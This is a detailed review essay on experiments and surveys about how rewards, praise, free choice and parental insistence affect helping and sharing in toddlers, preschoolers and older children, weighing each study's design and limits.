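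Because so many children had helped nearly every time, the researchers made the task harder for a second group of 48. They put a low barrier between the toys and the desk, and the experimenter no longer looked at the child or named the object. In the treatment phase, another adult gave the instructions instead of the parent. She ordered some children to help ("Go there, pick it up!"). With others, she drew attention to the problem and asked, "Do you want to help Maria?" The rest had no such adult in the room. In the test phase, children who had been ordered to help did so in 65 percent of trials, compared with 75 percent for those who had been asked and 72 percent for those without the second adult. These differences were again not statistically significant.

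These experiments are good evidence that two-year-olds do not need a parent watching to help, but weaker evidence that encouragement and orders make no difference. The researchers chose the size of the second experiment to detect effects as large as those of the toy cubes, so it could easily have missed moderate ones. The three children who never helped in its test phase had all been in the group that received orders. Three children are too few to prove anything, but cognitive evaluation theory would predict harm from such pressure. Warneken and Tomasello acknowledge that the children in these experiments might already have adopted a rule about helping from their parents, which would guide them whether or not a parent was present.

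However, the adult who needed the object could still see the toddlers helping, so Hepach, Haberl and colleagues (2016), in *Toddlers Help Anonymously*, put her behind a curtain. They showed 144 toddlers, aged 18 months, a box with a lever that sent a ball back to an adult on the other side. For half the toddlers, the adult dropped the ball in by accident and tried to reach it but couldn't. For the other half, she threw it in on purpose as part of a game. The table shows how many of the 24 toddlers in each group lifted the lever in the first two trials.

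| | Adult hidden behind curtain | Adult visible but ignoring the child | Adult visible and making eye contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning the ball to help | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Returning the ball as a game | 9 | 14 | 17 |

Toddlers played less when they could not see their adult partner, so they clearly noticed whether she was visible. They helped about as much in all three situations. But when she was hidden, as many toddlers lifted the lever in the game as lifted it to help, so some may have lifted it simply because they liked it.

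Hepach and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with 48 toddlers and more familiar tasks, such as stacking cans. This time the adult left the room before the accident, which someone outside caused by pulling a transparent string. The toddlers helped as much as when she was present. In another condition, she had wanted to get rid of the objects, and the researchers concluded that the toddlers were not just tidying up. So by 18 months, some children will help a person who cannot thank them at the time. Older children behave differently when they know that others are watching.

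Measurements of children's pupils have been harder to interpret. In the 2012 experiment, two-year-olds calmed down regardless of who helped, but *Intrinsic Altruism or Social Motivation* describes two follow-up studies by Hepach's team that fit less neatly with concern for the other person. In one, 12 objects lay on the floor, and an adult needed only six of them. Children whose pupils had widened more were quicker to pick up an object, though not necessarily one she needed. In the other, two- and three-year-olds believed they had spilled water on an adult's toy playground. Their pupils stayed wider if somebody else passed the towel than if they passed it themselves. If they had cared only about the adult, it should not have mattered who passed it. But children who think they have caused an accident have a special reason to want to put it right.

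Toddlers' pleasure in giving is easier to read from their faces, and Tan and colleagues found that it did not depend on how delighted the puppet seemed. But toddlers have already had more than a year of upbringing, and *Giving Leads to Happiness in Young Children* acknowledges that researchers can almost never completely rule out its influence.

### What parents contribute

Some developmental psychologists think that upbringing explains much of why children help. *The Social Origins of Human Prosociality* argues that infants begin by joining in with what adults are doing, without any intention to help, and that the wish to benefit someone develops over the second year. Suppose a one-year-old hands her father a sock while he is sorting the laundry. She may only want to take part. He thanks her and asks for another, and after months of such exchanges she begins to notice when he needs something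 and brings it for his sake.

Kärtner and Köster (2024), in *Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system*, accept that biology plays a part in helping. Infants start with inclinations, such as an interest in other people, and parents steer them by prompting some behaviors and discouraging others. In their view, a motive to help develops through many such exchanges, so calling it innate makes little sense.

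Several findings about one-year-olds fit this account. Dahl and Paulus, in *From Interest to Obligation*, note that one-year-olds often keep playing instead of helping, even when the task is simple, and that their help often looks like a game. *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?* reports that 18-month-olds' helping did not depend on whether the other person needed help. It also cites experiments by Barragan and Dweck in which infants helped far less if they had not first played with the experimenter. Most studies of toddlers' helping begin with a friendly warm-up, so the helping may be less spontaneous than it looks.

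The evidence on encouragement and praise is mixed. *Better Language* cites a study in which one-year-olds whose parents encouraged and praised their helping more often were more inclined to help them later, and a laboratory experiment in which an experimenter's encouragement and praise had a similar effect. Warneken and Tomasello cite a study in which toddlers whose parents more often praised or otherwise rewarded them for helping on request were less helpful to their peers two years later. The two parent studies are correlational, so they don't show what the parents' behavior caused. Parents may respond more to children who help a lot, or push harder when children help little.

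*Helping Infants to Help* (Vreden, Köster and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies, with 273 infants in Uganda and the United Kingdom. When the infants were 16 months old, their mothers had a few minutes to get them to put three objects in a box, and the researchers rated the mothers' insistence from 0 to 3. When the infants were 16 months old and again when they were 22 months old, an experimenter dropped cups and a bottle and recorded whether they gave them back. The experimenter did not thank the infants who did.

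Infants with more insistent mothers helped the experimenter more. With each extra point of insistence, the odds of helping were almost 50 percent higher. The difference in helping between infants with the least and most insistent mothers was about as large as the difference between 16-month-olds and 22-month-olds. This pattern did not differ reliably between the countries. Mothers in Britain asked, pleaded and explained more, but British infants whose mothers did this more were no more helpful.

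This result conflicts with the 2013 experiment, in which orders from an adult had no effect. A few commands from a stranger may have much less effect than months of requests from a mother who expects her child to help. But Vreden and colleagues did not assign mothers to be insistent, so mothers may insist more with infants who are already willing, or insistent mothers may do other things that encourage helping, such as giving children more chores.

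The effect of praise may also depend on age. Dahl (2012) found that mothers praised younger children's helping more than older children's, and found tentative signs that the two age groups responded to praise differently. Dahl suggests that praise may be crucial while the ability to help is emerging and matter less once helping is well established. This would explain why praise made no difference to the German 20-month-olds, all of whom had already shown that they would help. It would also mean that they were too old for the experiment to show how they had started helping. The cubes could have reduced the children's motivation to help whether it was innate or learned from their parents' thanks.

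## Three-year-olds rewarded for sharing, and children left free to choose

Sharing requires a child to give up something she could have kept, whereas helping by picking up a pen takes only a few seconds away from play. Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016), in *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, tested whether rewards affect sharing the same way they affect helping. They ran two studies in German day-care centers, each with 48 three-year-olds in three groups of 16.

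### Marbles, dice and stickers

Each child played with a bee puppet, which a second experimenter operated. The child and the puppet each had a box that stood for a hungry "marble monster", and whoever fed their monster best would win. They had to pull the two ends of a rope at the same time to send four marbles rolling toward them. In the practice rounds, each player got two. The researchers then altered the apparatus so that, in what looked like an accident, the child got three marbles and the puppet got one. The child could make the split equal by giving the puppet a marble.

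This happened three times in the treatment phase. In the neutral group, the puppet remarked that it had only one marble, then said it wanted as many as the child had, and finally asked for one. It stopped as soon as the child shared. In the praise group, it did the same, then thanked the child and said, "That was really nice of you." In the gift group, the puppet offered a present in exchange for a marble: a balloon the first time, then a rubber bracelet, then an animal-shaped eraser. Only children who shared all three times went on to the tests, which excluded four children in the first study.

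Nobody rewarded or praised the children in the three tests that followed. In the first, the child and the puppet again won marbles together, three for the child and one for the puppet. The puppet looked back and forth between the marbles but did not ask for any. In the gift group, it also announced that it would give no more gifts, although the child could see plenty left in the box. In the second test, the experimenter handed three dice to the child and one to the puppet, explaining that monsters eat dice too. In the third, she gave the child six stickers and the puppet an empty box, and the child could keep the stickers or share them. Psychologists call this a dictator game because one player alone decides the split.

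In the second study, the experimenter, not the puppet, gave the gifts and the praise. The table compares the gift group with the other two groups in both studies. A *p* value is the probability that chance alone would produce differences at least as large as those observed, and psychologists usually want it below .05.

| Test | Study 1: puppet gave the gifts | Study 2: experimenter gave the gifts |
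|---|---|---|
| Marbles won together | Gift group shared less (*p* = .002) | Gift group shared less, but not reliably (*p* = .075) |
| Dice handed out | Gift group never shared; the others did in about 25% of trials (*p* = .02) | Gift group shared once in 48 trials; the others did in about 36% (*p* = .018) |
| Six stickers to divide | Gift group gave fewer (*p* = .02) | No reliable difference in number (*p* = .38) |

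Children who had received praise shared about as much as those in the neutral group. That is weak evidence about praise, because most of these children shared their marbles nearly every time and could hardly have shared more.

### Punishing a partner who stopped paying

Ulber and colleagues ran the second study because, in the first, the puppet that wanted the marbles was also the one that had stopped giving presents. Three-year-olds share more with a partner who has shared with them, so the children in the gift group may have refused to share because the puppet had stopped giving to them. They could have cared about fairness as much as before but decided that this puppet didn't deserve any marbles.

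In the second study, the experimenter pointed out that the puppet had only one marble and promised the child a gift for sharing. In the tests, she left the room while the child and puppet played for marbles, so there were no more gifts. The puppet had never offered any gifts and treated all three groups the same way, so the children had no reason to hold a grudge against it.

The treatment had a weaker effect on marbles this time, accounting for 11 percent of the variation in children's sharing, compared with 24 percent in the first study. When the researchers pooled the 96 children, the difference between the treatments was highly reliable, *F*(2, 90) = 8.71, and they found no sign that the two studies differed. But half of the pooled children came from the study with the flaw, so this analysis can't rule out that the flaw affected the results. With 16 children in each group, the researchers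 could also have missed a real difference between the studies.

The dice are better evidence, because the gift group almost never shared them even when the puppet had done nothing wrong. The sticker results are harder to interpret. In the first study, five of the 16 children in the gift group kept all six stickers, compared with one of the other 32. That gap disappeared in the second study, as one would expect if some children in the first had been getting even with the puppet. Ulber and colleagues consider this possibility but also point out that the experimenter was in the room during the sticker test. Children in the second study may have hoped that she would reward them again. The gift group in that study did share less readily, needing an average of 2.9 prompts from the puppet before giving anything, compared with 0.9 in the praise group and 1.3 in the neutral group.

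The second study is also flawed, because children in the gift group had shared while an adult stood by and encouraged them, whereas the other children had shared while she was out of the room. When she left for the marble and dice tests, the gift group lost her encouragement as well as the presents. In the first study she had been outside for all three groups, so her absence cannot explain that result. Resentment could explain the first study's result and the adult's absence could explain the second's, but one explanation could account for most of both: the gifts themselves made the children less willing to share.

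### From marbles to dice

Nobody had offered these children anything for sharing dice. If they had learned only that sharing a marble earned them a present, they should have shared the dice as often as everyone else. Their reluctance to do so is evidence of generalization, the spread of a behavior to situations in which nobody has rewarded it. Ulber and colleagues take it as strong evidence that a single intrinsic motive for fairness underlies all three kinds of sharing.

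That claim goes beyond what the dice results show. The objects and the way the children got them had changed, but each child was still playing with the same puppet in the same session of about 25 minutes. A child who had come to think of sharing with this puppet as something people reward would also have kept the dice. As in the toddler experiment, the researchers did not test whether the effect extended to other people or lasted until the next day.

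It is also doubtful that the motive was intrinsic in the strict sense of enjoyment. Across both studies, children shared in about 80 percent of the marble trials but only about 20 percent of the dice trials, presumably because they felt that a partner who had helped win the marbles had a claim to them. *Motivation Counts* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports that Chinese three- and five-year-olds also shared more when the other player had helped earn the items, but sharing made them happier only when they owed the other player nothing. The German children may have evened up the marbles because it was fair, without enjoying it much. Ulber and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the children were born with this sense of fairness or learned it from adults.

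### Giving up a sticker they could have kept

Self-perception theory predicts that a child who gives something up with no outside reason will conclude that she wanted to, and will then share more. Chernyak and Kushnir (2013) tested this prediction in *Giving Preschoolers Choice Increases Sharing Behavior*, with American children aged about three to five.

In their first experiment, 72 children heard that a toy dog called Doggie was feeling very sad, and the experimenter showed each of them a star sticker. She told 24 children that they could either keep the sticker or give it to Doggie. Another 24 could choose between giving it to Doggie and letting her put it away, so they gave up nothing by sharing. She told the remaining 24 that they had to give it to Doggie so that he would feel better. She said "Good job!" to all 72 children, whatever they had done.

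Next, the children met another sad puppet, Ellie, and got three new stickers, which they could keep or share. Three stickers do not divide evenly, so each child had to favor either herself or Ellie. Of the children who had given up a sticker they could have kept, 74 percent gave Ellie most of the new ones, reliably more than in either of the other groups. Those two groups did not differ from each other.

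Children became more generous only when they freely chose to give up a sticker they could have kept. Those who were ordered to give Doggie a sticker lost one too, but the loss alone did not make them generous. Children who chose to give Doggie a sticker they could not have kept were no more generous than those who had to give theirs. This fits self-perception theory rather well. A girl who obeys an order can explain her gift by the order, and a girl who gives away something she could never have had learns little about how much she cares. Only a girl who chooses to give up a sticker she wanted has to explain the gift by her concern for Doggie.

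One simpler explanation was that resisting temptation makes children more generous, whatever they resist it for. Chernyak and Kushnir therefore gave another 24 children a hard choice that had nothing to do with sharing. They could play with the sticker at once or put it in a box to take home, and all but one put it in the box. These children were less generous to Ellie than those who had given up a sticker for Doggie, so practice in self-control does not explain the result. However, they also had not heard about a sad dog, so the two groups differed in more than the kind of choice they made.

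Children who gave away a sticker might also have shared more later because they had decided that they didn't like stickers much, or simply because they had started giving. In the last experiment, half of the 48 children could keep a colorful rubber frog or give it to Doggie, and the other half had the same choice with a small torn piece of paper. (In a separate group of 20 children, 19 preferred the frog.) Children who gave away the frog were again more generous when sharing stickers with Ellie than those who gave away the paper, and about two-thirds of them gave her most of the stickers. Giving away a frog doesn't teach a child whether she likes stickers, and the children with the paper had practiced giving just as much.

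### The children who kept the first sticker

Chernyak and Kushnir based these comparisons only on children who had given Doggie the first item. In the first experiment, they left out five of the 24 children who could have kept the sticker, but only one from each of the other groups. The five were presumably less generous than average, so leaving them out could have exaggerated the effect of choosing to give something up.

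Excluding the five children probably did not matter much. Chernyak and Kushnir report nearly identical results with everyone included. Even if all five had kept most of their new stickers, 14 of the 24 children, or 58 percent, would still have favored Ellie. In *Preschoolers' Selfish Sharing Is Reduced by Prior Experience With Proportional Generosity*, Chernyak, Trieu and Kushnir (2017) put the usual figure at 26 to 33 percent for children whose first choice had required no sacrifice or had not involved sharing.

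In that later paper, the researchers kept every child in the analysis and varied the size of the sacrifice more finely. They gave each of 50 preschoolers one to four stickers and let them give one to Doggie. Nearly all did. The larger the share of their stickers this took, the more likely they were to give Ellie most of the next three. In a second experiment, 49 children had four stickers to divide with Ellie, so they could split them evenly, and 29 did. Only five gave her more than half, but children who had made a larger sacrifice for Doggie were less likely to keep most of the stickers for themselves.

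These children were not making up for their losses, since those who had given away their only sticker were later the least selfish. But Chernyak and colleagues acknowledge that a child who starts with four stickers may feel entitled to more. Children may also have wanted to look consistent in front of the experimenter. Tan and colleagues found that toddlers were no happier giving away their own crackers than somebody else's, so if preschoolers are similar, extra pleasure in making a sacrifice is a less likely explanation.

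The children may not have been reasoning about their choices at all. When the experimenter asked whether they had chosen to give Doggie the sticker or had to, 73 percent repeated whichever answer she had mentioned last. Chernyak and Kushnir suggest that children this young draw only a modest conclusion, such as that they like to share, rather than that they are a certain kind of person.

### When free choice makes no difference

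Later experiments found less benefit from choice. In *The impact of choice on young children's prosocial motivation* (2017), five-year-olds who had chosen whether to help did more for an absent child afterward than those who had been told to help, even though they could have played an attractive game instead. The effect was stronger in girls. Choice made no difference among three-year-olds. Müller's Dutch master's thesis, *Prosocial Behavior Among Toddlers and Young Preschoolers* (2020), also found that three-year-olds shared about as much after a command as after a free choice.

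Wu, Zhang and Zhao (2023), in *Who Makes the Choice?*, adapted the Doggie experiment for 70 Chinese children aged four and five. One group chose whether to give a sticker to a sad monkey. A second group was told that their mother said they had to, and a third that the experimenter said so. All three groups later gave a new puppet about two of their three stickers. Children who had a poor relationship with their mother felt less happy about sharing on her orders than about sharing by choice, but they were not reliably less generous afterward.

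In a second experiment with 84 children, Wu and colleagues used more attractive stickers and varied the mother's message. One group heard that their mother wanted them to give the monkey a sticker to make it feel better. Another heard that they had to give one whether or not they wanted to. More than 90 percent of both groups obeyed, while only 60 percent of the children with a free choice gave the monkey anything. When the children later had five stickers to divide with a new puppet, those who had heard a reason gave about one more than either of the other groups.

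Wu and colleagues also excluded children who had not shared at first, but in their study this made the result more convincing. They excluded 12 of the 30 children who were given a free choice. The remaining children should have been unusually generous, but they still gave less than the children who had heard a reason.

The researchers suggest that Chinese children may feel freer than Western children when they follow a trusted mother's wishes. But they tested no Western children, and the American children under orders had also heard that the sticker would make Doggie feel better. A simpler possibility is that the reason given for sharing mattered more than who made the decision. In the second experiment, the experimenter told the children with a free choice only that they could keep the sticker or give it to the monkey. To separate the effects of reason and choice, researchers would need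 to tell another group that the sticker would cheer the monkey up and then let them choose whether to keep it.

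## Schoolchildren whose parents use rewards at home

The toddlers and preschoolers in these experiments got a few rewards from a near-stranger in a single session. At home, parents may reward a child for helping with treats, toys or money over many years. In *Effects of Rewards on Children's Prosocial Motivation*, Richard Fabes and colleagues (1989) gave schoolchildren a toy for helping and asked their mothers about rewards at home.

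Dewar (2020) describes the procedure in a guide for parents. Children in grades two to five, roughly seven to eleven years old, could sort stacks of colored paper. The experimenters told all of them that this would benefit children in the hospital, and promised some of them a small toy for doing it. Afterwards the children could sort as much or as little paper as they liked, and this time the experimenters mentioned neither the toy nor the hospital. Those who had earned a toy spent less time sorting than the others and sorted less paper.

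The toy did harm even though sorting paper is a dull job, with little enjoyment to spoil. This suggests that a reward can weaken other reasons for doing something, such as wanting to help a sick child. However, the experimenters didn't mention the hospital in the second round. Some children may not have realized that the extra sorting would help anyone, and some may have liked sorting. The omission can't explain the gap between the groups, since both were treated the same way, but it leaves some doubt about which motive the toy weakened.

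Receiving a toy as a reward reduced motivation to help most among children whose parents routinely used material rewards at home. Mothers who favored rewards also described their children as less helpful in everyday life.

### Did the rewards or the reluctance come first?

The experimenters decided only who would get a toy, not which mothers would use rewards. The results therefore don't establish that these mothers made their children less willing to help by rewarding them for it. At least three explanations fit the mothers' answers.

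One possibility is that rewards at home weaken a child's own motive to help. A boy who gets a treat whenever he sets the table may come to think of the chore as something he does for treats.

In the second explanation, parents turn to rewards because their child rarely helps. Suppose the boy never sets the table when his father asks, so his father tries a sticker chart. The parents next door don't think of using one because their daughter sets the table unasked. A survey of the two families would find that the child with the sticker chart helps less, even if the chart had led him to help more than before.

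The third possibility is that something else about the family affects both the parents' use of rewards and the child's kindness. Parents who are short of time might rely on quick rewards and also have fewer chances to show a child how to look after other people. Shared genes could also play a part. A mother who thinks that people seldom do anything without getting something in return may use more rewards and also notice less of her child's kindness. In that case, part of the difference would come from how she describes her child, not from how the child behaves.

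The results of the sorting task slightly favor the first explanation, but not in its simplest form. If years of rewards had already removed most of these children's wish to help, the toy could not have reduced it much further. The larger drop makes more sense if they still wanted to help but had learned to treat a job as something done in exchange for a prize, and so stopped when no prize was offered. They may also have learned to see prizes as a form of pressure, as cognitive evaluation theory would suggest. Or they may just have been surer than the other children that they would get a second toy, and more disappointed when they didn't.

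An experiment could separate these explanations most clearly. Researchers would ask randomly chosen families to start or stop rewarding help for a few months, then compare how often their children helped without a reward with how often children did so in families that had changed nothing. Comparing siblings would be a weaker test, but it would rule out differences between households. If parents reward one child more than another, researchers could check whether that child was less helpful before the rewards began.

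A more practical method is to measure both rewards and helping at least twice. If rewards reduce helping, children who get more of them at eight should become less helpful by ten than other children who were equally helpful at eight. If parents use rewards because their children are reluctant to help, children who help little at eight should be getting more rewards by ten. Researchers can test both directions in the same families, though a third factor that changes over time could still distort the results. *Positive parenting and children's prosocial behavior in eight countries* (2019) uses a two-wave design of this kind and notes that few studies have tested whether positive parenting and prosocial behavior affect each other.

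Studies can sometimes show clearly whether parents influence children's behavior or the reverse. In *Paternal and Maternal Warmth and the Development of Prosociality among Preschoolers*, mothers and fathers reported on themselves and their children when the children were 18, 36 and 54 months old. Warmer parents had children who later became more prosocial, but more prosocial children did not have parents who later became warmer. However, parents probably decide to use a sticker chart more deliberately than they show warmth, and usually to fix a problem, so a child's behavior is more likely to influence that decision.

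### What parents usually do when a child helps

Parents seldom respond to a child's help the way the experimenters did. Joan Grusec (1991) had mothers of four- and seven-year-olds record what their children did at home. When a child helped without being asked, the mothers mostly responded with thanks, smiles or praise.

Spanish teenagers describe their parents in much the same way. In *Longitudinal paths between parents' use of rewards and young adolescents' moral traits*, Carlo, Samper and colleagues (2022) asked them to rate how well statements described their parents, from 1 (poorly) to 5 (very well). Statements about praise and approval for helping averaged 3.76, while those about gifts, money and privileges averaged 1.90. One statement about material rewards described a parent who had introduced a reward system so that the student would do more at home. Unlike a parent who thanks a child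 for helping, a parent who sets up such a system is trying to get help that isn't happening. This makes it more plausible that reluctance often comes before the reward.

Dewar cites two observational studies in which mothers who praised their preschoolers' good deeds tended to have more generous and helpful children. Here too, it is unclear whether the praise or the helpfulness came first. The problem is more obvious with praise, because a child has to do a good deed before her mother can praise it.

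### Following teenagers for two years

The Spanish survey is one of the few studies of material rewards that followed children over time. The researchers recruited 417 students from 11 schools in Valencia, whose average age was 14.7 at the start, and surveyed them once a year for three years. The students described the rewards their parents gave in the first year and their own helping in the first and third years.

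The researchers asked about six kinds of helping, and the table shows how each was related to rewards reported two years earlier. The figures are correlations (*r*), which run from −1 to 1. A positive figure means students whose parents gave more rewards reported more of that kind of helping, a negative one means they reported less, and zero means no relationship.

| Helping reported in the third year | Gifts, money and privileges | Praise and approval |
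|---|---|---|
| Altruistic (expecting little or nothing back) | −.19 | −.02 |
| Public (in front of other people) | .14 | .01 |
| Anonymous | .24 | .17 |
| When someone is upset | .04 | .24 |
| When someone asks | −.01 | .22 |
| In an emergency | .03 | .19 |

Students whose parents gave more material rewards were slightly less altruistic and slightly more inclined to help in public. But they were no less likely to say that they comforted people, helped when asked or helped in a crisis. They also reported more anonymous helping, which one would not expect of teenagers who had learned to help for a reward. However, this link was not reliable in the researchers' full statistical model.

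The altruism result depends largely on what the altruism questions measure. One asks whether students agree that a main attraction of helping is looking good. Agreeing lowers a student's score, even if she helps her neighbors every week. The negative figure is therefore better evidence of a link between material rewards and a more self-interested view of helping than of a link between material rewards and less helping.

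The correlation of −.19 is also small, meaning that differences in material rewards account for about 4 percent of the variation in students' altruism scores. The correlation was stronger in the first year, at −.35, so most of the pattern was there before the study began. The published correlations imply that among students who started with equal altruism scores, the link between rewards and later altruism shrinks to about −.07, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers also found no direct path from material rewards to any kind of helping in their own model, which took account of gender and several other measures as well.

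The study did find an indirect link between material rewards and altruism. In the second year, students read short stories, such as one about a girl on her way to a party who meets another girl with an injured leg. They then rated possible reasons for helping or not helping, from how much fun the party would be to how the girl would feel about herself afterwards. Students who reported more material rewards gave slightly less weight to reasons like how the girl would feel about herself (*r* = −.10), and students who gave such reasons less weight were less altruistic a year later. The combined effect was −.02, which means that scoring one standard deviation higher on material rewards would lower a student's altruism score by a fiftieth of a standard deviation through this path.

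Rewards may not have caused even that small effect. The model adjusted for students' earlier helping but not for their earlier moral reasoning, so rewards might have been associated with a type of reasoning the students already used. The researchers also asked about rewards only in the first year, so they could not test whether parents offered more rewards because their teenagers were unhelpful. Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that children's behavior may influence parents' use of rewards, and they recommend experiments to test this.

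Praise and approval did somewhat better. Students who reported more of them were more sympathetic a year later, and more sympathetic students were more helpful the year after that. These indirect effects were also small, between .03 and .06 for the helpful acts they increased. Praise and approval were also directly linked to helping people who were upset and people who asked for help. Because every answer came from the students, part of this may reflect their outlook, since a teenager who feels good about her family may both remember more praise and think of herself as kind.

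Other surveys link helping more consistently to praise than to material rewards. In *The Effects of Perceptions of Parents Use of Social and Material Rewards*, Carlo, Samper and colleagues (2016) surveyed 640 Spanish and 552 American adolescents, and those who reported more praise and approval generally reported more helping. The 2022 paper describes three earlier surveys of material rewards. One found the same pattern of less altruistic and more public helping. In another, Spanish teenagers who received more material rewards were less sympathetic and so less helpful in emotional situations and emergencies. In the third, of low-income American teenagers, material rewards had no reliable indirect effect on helping. All three measured everything at one time, so they cannot show whether the rewards or the behavior came first.

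The surveys provide little evidence that an occasional treat for helping will make a child selfish. But they are a poor test of frequent rewards, because few of the Valencia students' parents seem to have used material rewards much.

### Why parents reach for stickers

Parents use rewards because they work while they last. Hao and Du adapted the 1989 sorting task for the experiment in which preschoolers sorted red and green cards for a sick child. Their results imply that promising stickers raised the number of cards sorted by about 1.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.9 for telling children that helping is right and 0.8 for promising praise. The stickers worked about equally well at ages three, four and five.

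Telling children that the sick child was miserable worked even better, with an effect of about 1.6 standard deviations. This gives parents who want more help right away a free alternative to rewards, one that keeps the child's attention on the person in need. The advantage may not carry over to chores such as laundry, which arouse less pity than a sick child with nothing to play with. Unlike the original task, Hao and Du's version had no unrewarded test phase, so it cannot show whether stickers undermine children's other motives.

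### Children who rarely help

Defenders of rewards can reply that these concerns apply only to children who would have helped anyway. If a girl never helps, a reward has no habit to undermine and might at least get her started. Once she has helped a few times, she may notice that people are pleased, or find that she likes being useful.

There is good evidence that rewards can get children to help. In *The Effect of Various Reward Situations on Children's Helping Behaviour*, Guttmann, Bar-Tal and Leiser studied 96 boys from kindergarten and second grade. They promised one group a material reward for helping and another a social reward, mentioned an unspecified reward to a third group, and offered the rest nothing. The more concrete the reward, the more boys helped. This suggests that rewards can persuade some children who would otherwise have done nothing, since the researchers looked at how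 many boys helped and not only at how much the willing ones did.

The experiments that found harm do not contradict Guttmann and colleagues' result, because they left out reluctant children. Toddlers who never brought the experimenter a dropped object did not reach the test phase, and neither did three-year-olds who would not share their marbles. Guttmann and colleagues' result covers only helping with a reward on offer, so it does not show whether reluctant children keep helping after the rewards stop.

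The 1989 experiment gives some reason to doubt that rewards are safest for less helpful children. The toy did the most harm in families that relied on rewards, where mothers described their children as less helpful than other mothers did. But these children may still have helped fairly often, so the experiment did not test the effect on children who hardly help at all. A better test would select such children, reward half of them for several weeks, and then compare how often the two halves help when no reward is offered.

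## Children told they are helpful people

A girl who gives away a sticker she wanted to keep may conclude that she cares about the puppet who got it. An adult can also tell her so. Character praise attributes a good act to the kind of person the child is ("you are a helpful person"), while action praise is only about the act ("that was a helpful thing to do"). The experiments with toy cubes and marbles used action praise, and children who heard it went on to help and share about as much as children who had not.

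Some evidence suggests that complimenting the child encourages kindness more than complimenting the behavior does. Many parents take care to compliment only the behavior, as the psychologist Adam Grant noted in a 2014 newspaper article about raising moral children.

### Marbles for poor children

In *Attribution, Reinforcement, and Altruism* (1980), Joan Grusec and Erica Redler studied seven- and eight-year-olds who had won marbles in a game and donated some to poor children. An adult told every child that they had shared quite a bit. The researchers randomly assigned some children to hear nothing more, some to hear also that giving the marbles was "a nice and helpful thing to do," and the rest to hear also that they were "a very nice and helpful person," the kind who likes to help others whenever possible.

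Both kinds of praise increased donations when the children next had winnings to give away. Grusec and Redler then tested whether the effect extended to other kinds of generosity. The children could share pencils with schoolmates, and later make drawings and collect craft materials for children in the hospital. Grant reports that about two weeks after the praise, the children praised for their character were much more generous than those praised for their action.

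Psychologists call it internalization when a rule or value first urged by others becomes the child's own reason for acting. A child who has internalized generosity should be generous with pencils as well as marbles, so the later tests are the important ones. But the two compliments differed in breadth as well as target. The action praise mentioned marbles and poor children, while the character praise mentioned helping people in general. A fairer comparison would have used a phrase like "it's good to help people whenever you can," which is just as broad but is not about the child.

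Grusec and Redler also tested younger and older children, and found that praising character had an advantage over praising the act only at about eight. Character praise had no lasting benefit for five-year-olds, and both kinds of praise worked for ten-year-olds. Grant suggests that five-year-olds are too young to think of their character as stable, while children of around eight are forming a sense of identity. Ten-year-olds may not need an adult to tell them they are helpful people, because they can work that out for themselves when they hear that sharing was a nice thing to do.

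Mills and Grusec (1989), in *Cognitive, Affective, and Behavioral Consequences of Praising Altruism*, gave character praise, another kind of praise or no praise to eight- and nine-year-olds, the age at which the difference had appeared in the original experiment. Only character praise had a positive effect, both on how much the children shared and on how they saw themselves. This fits the idea that children share more because they have come to think of themselves as generous, although the sharing could also have changed how they saw themselves. One of the two researchers had also run the original experiment, so this study is not an independent check.

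### Tidy fifth graders and a contrary result

Telling children what they are like can also lead them to behave in ways they rarely have before. In *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior*, Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975) tried to teach fifth graders not to litter and to clean up after others. Adults repeatedly told one group that they were neat and tidy people, and another that they should be neat and tidy. A control group heard neither message. The children told they were tidy increased their use of the wastebasket more than either of the other groups (charted in Macmillan's textbook figure *Effect of attribution compared with persuasion*). The researchers took the last measurement several weeks after the first.

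Miller and his colleagues thought that persuasion often fails because it implies criticism. A girl who is told she should be tidy can infer that her teacher thinks she isn't. If the teacher tells her she is already tidy, she has nothing to resent and may not notice that the teacher is trying to change her.

No group in the litter study heard praise for throwing things away, so the study does not show that character praise works better than action praise. The researchers included a similar group in their study of second-grade math. Pupils credited with ability or motivation improved more than pupils who were only urged to do well, but those who were simply rewarded for solving problems also did well. Henderlong and Lepper admire the study for its realistic setting but class it as quasi-experimental, and differences between classrooms may explain part of the result.

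One experiment from the same period found no benefit from telling children why they had been generous. In *The Effects of Positive Reinforcement, Attributions, and Punishment on Model Induced Altruism in Children* (1978), Rushton and Teachman got children to share their winnings by letting them watch an adult do so. The adult then approved of the children's sharing or called it silly. Approval increased sharing and disapproval reduced it, and the difference was still there two weeks later. The researchers also varied what the children heard about their reasons for sharing, but the three versions made no difference. The extra generosity did not carry over to another task.

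This is hard to reconcile with Grusec and Redler's result. A remark about character may have less effect when the child has another explanation for what she did. In another 1978 experiment, *Modeling, Direct Instruction, and Attributions*, Grusec, Kuczynski and colleagues found that such remarks increased later giving among children who had copied a generous adult, but not among children who had given because they were told to. Orders had not made children more generous in the Doggie experiment either. But this explanation doesn't account for Rushton and Teachman's result, because the children in their study had also copied an adult. These mixed results suggest that character praise can make generosity spread, but doesn't do so reliably.

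### "Helping" and "being a helper"

Bryan, Master and Walton (2014), in *"Helping" Versus "Being a Helper"*, tested whether the noun "helper" could have some of the effect of character praise on children who had not yet helped. They studied 149 children aged three to six in two experiments. An adult first talked to the children about helping, using sentences such as "Some children choose to help" with one group and "Some children choose to be helpers" with another. In a baseline group, the adult did not mention helping.

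The children then played with toys, and the adult gave them four chances to stop playing and help. They could pick up a mess, open a container, put toys away or gather spilled crayons. Children who had heard the noun "helper" helped significantly more than those who had heard the verb "help". In his book *Originals* (2016), Grant puts the increase at 22 to 29 percent. UC San Diego's *Want a Young Child to “Help” or “Be a Helper”?* reports that the children who heard the verb helped no more than the baseline group.

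In the second experiment, hearing the noun still increased helping even though the person who needed help was a new adult. The children were therefore not just trying to please the person who had talked about helpers. Bryan and colleagues conclude that children want a positive identity and that adults can use this wish to encourage helping. But "helper" is also a sought-after daily job in many American preschools, so some children may have taken the word as an invitation to play a familiar role.

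The children in the helper experiments were mostly younger than the eight-year-olds for whom character praise had worked best. If five-year-olds cannot yet think of themselves as a stable kind of person, it is odd that the word "helper" affected them. Timing may explain the difference, because the helper experiments measured what children did soon after hearing the word, whereas Grusec and Redler looked for lasting effects. A four-year-old may like the idea of being a helper one morning but no longer think of herself as one two weeks later.

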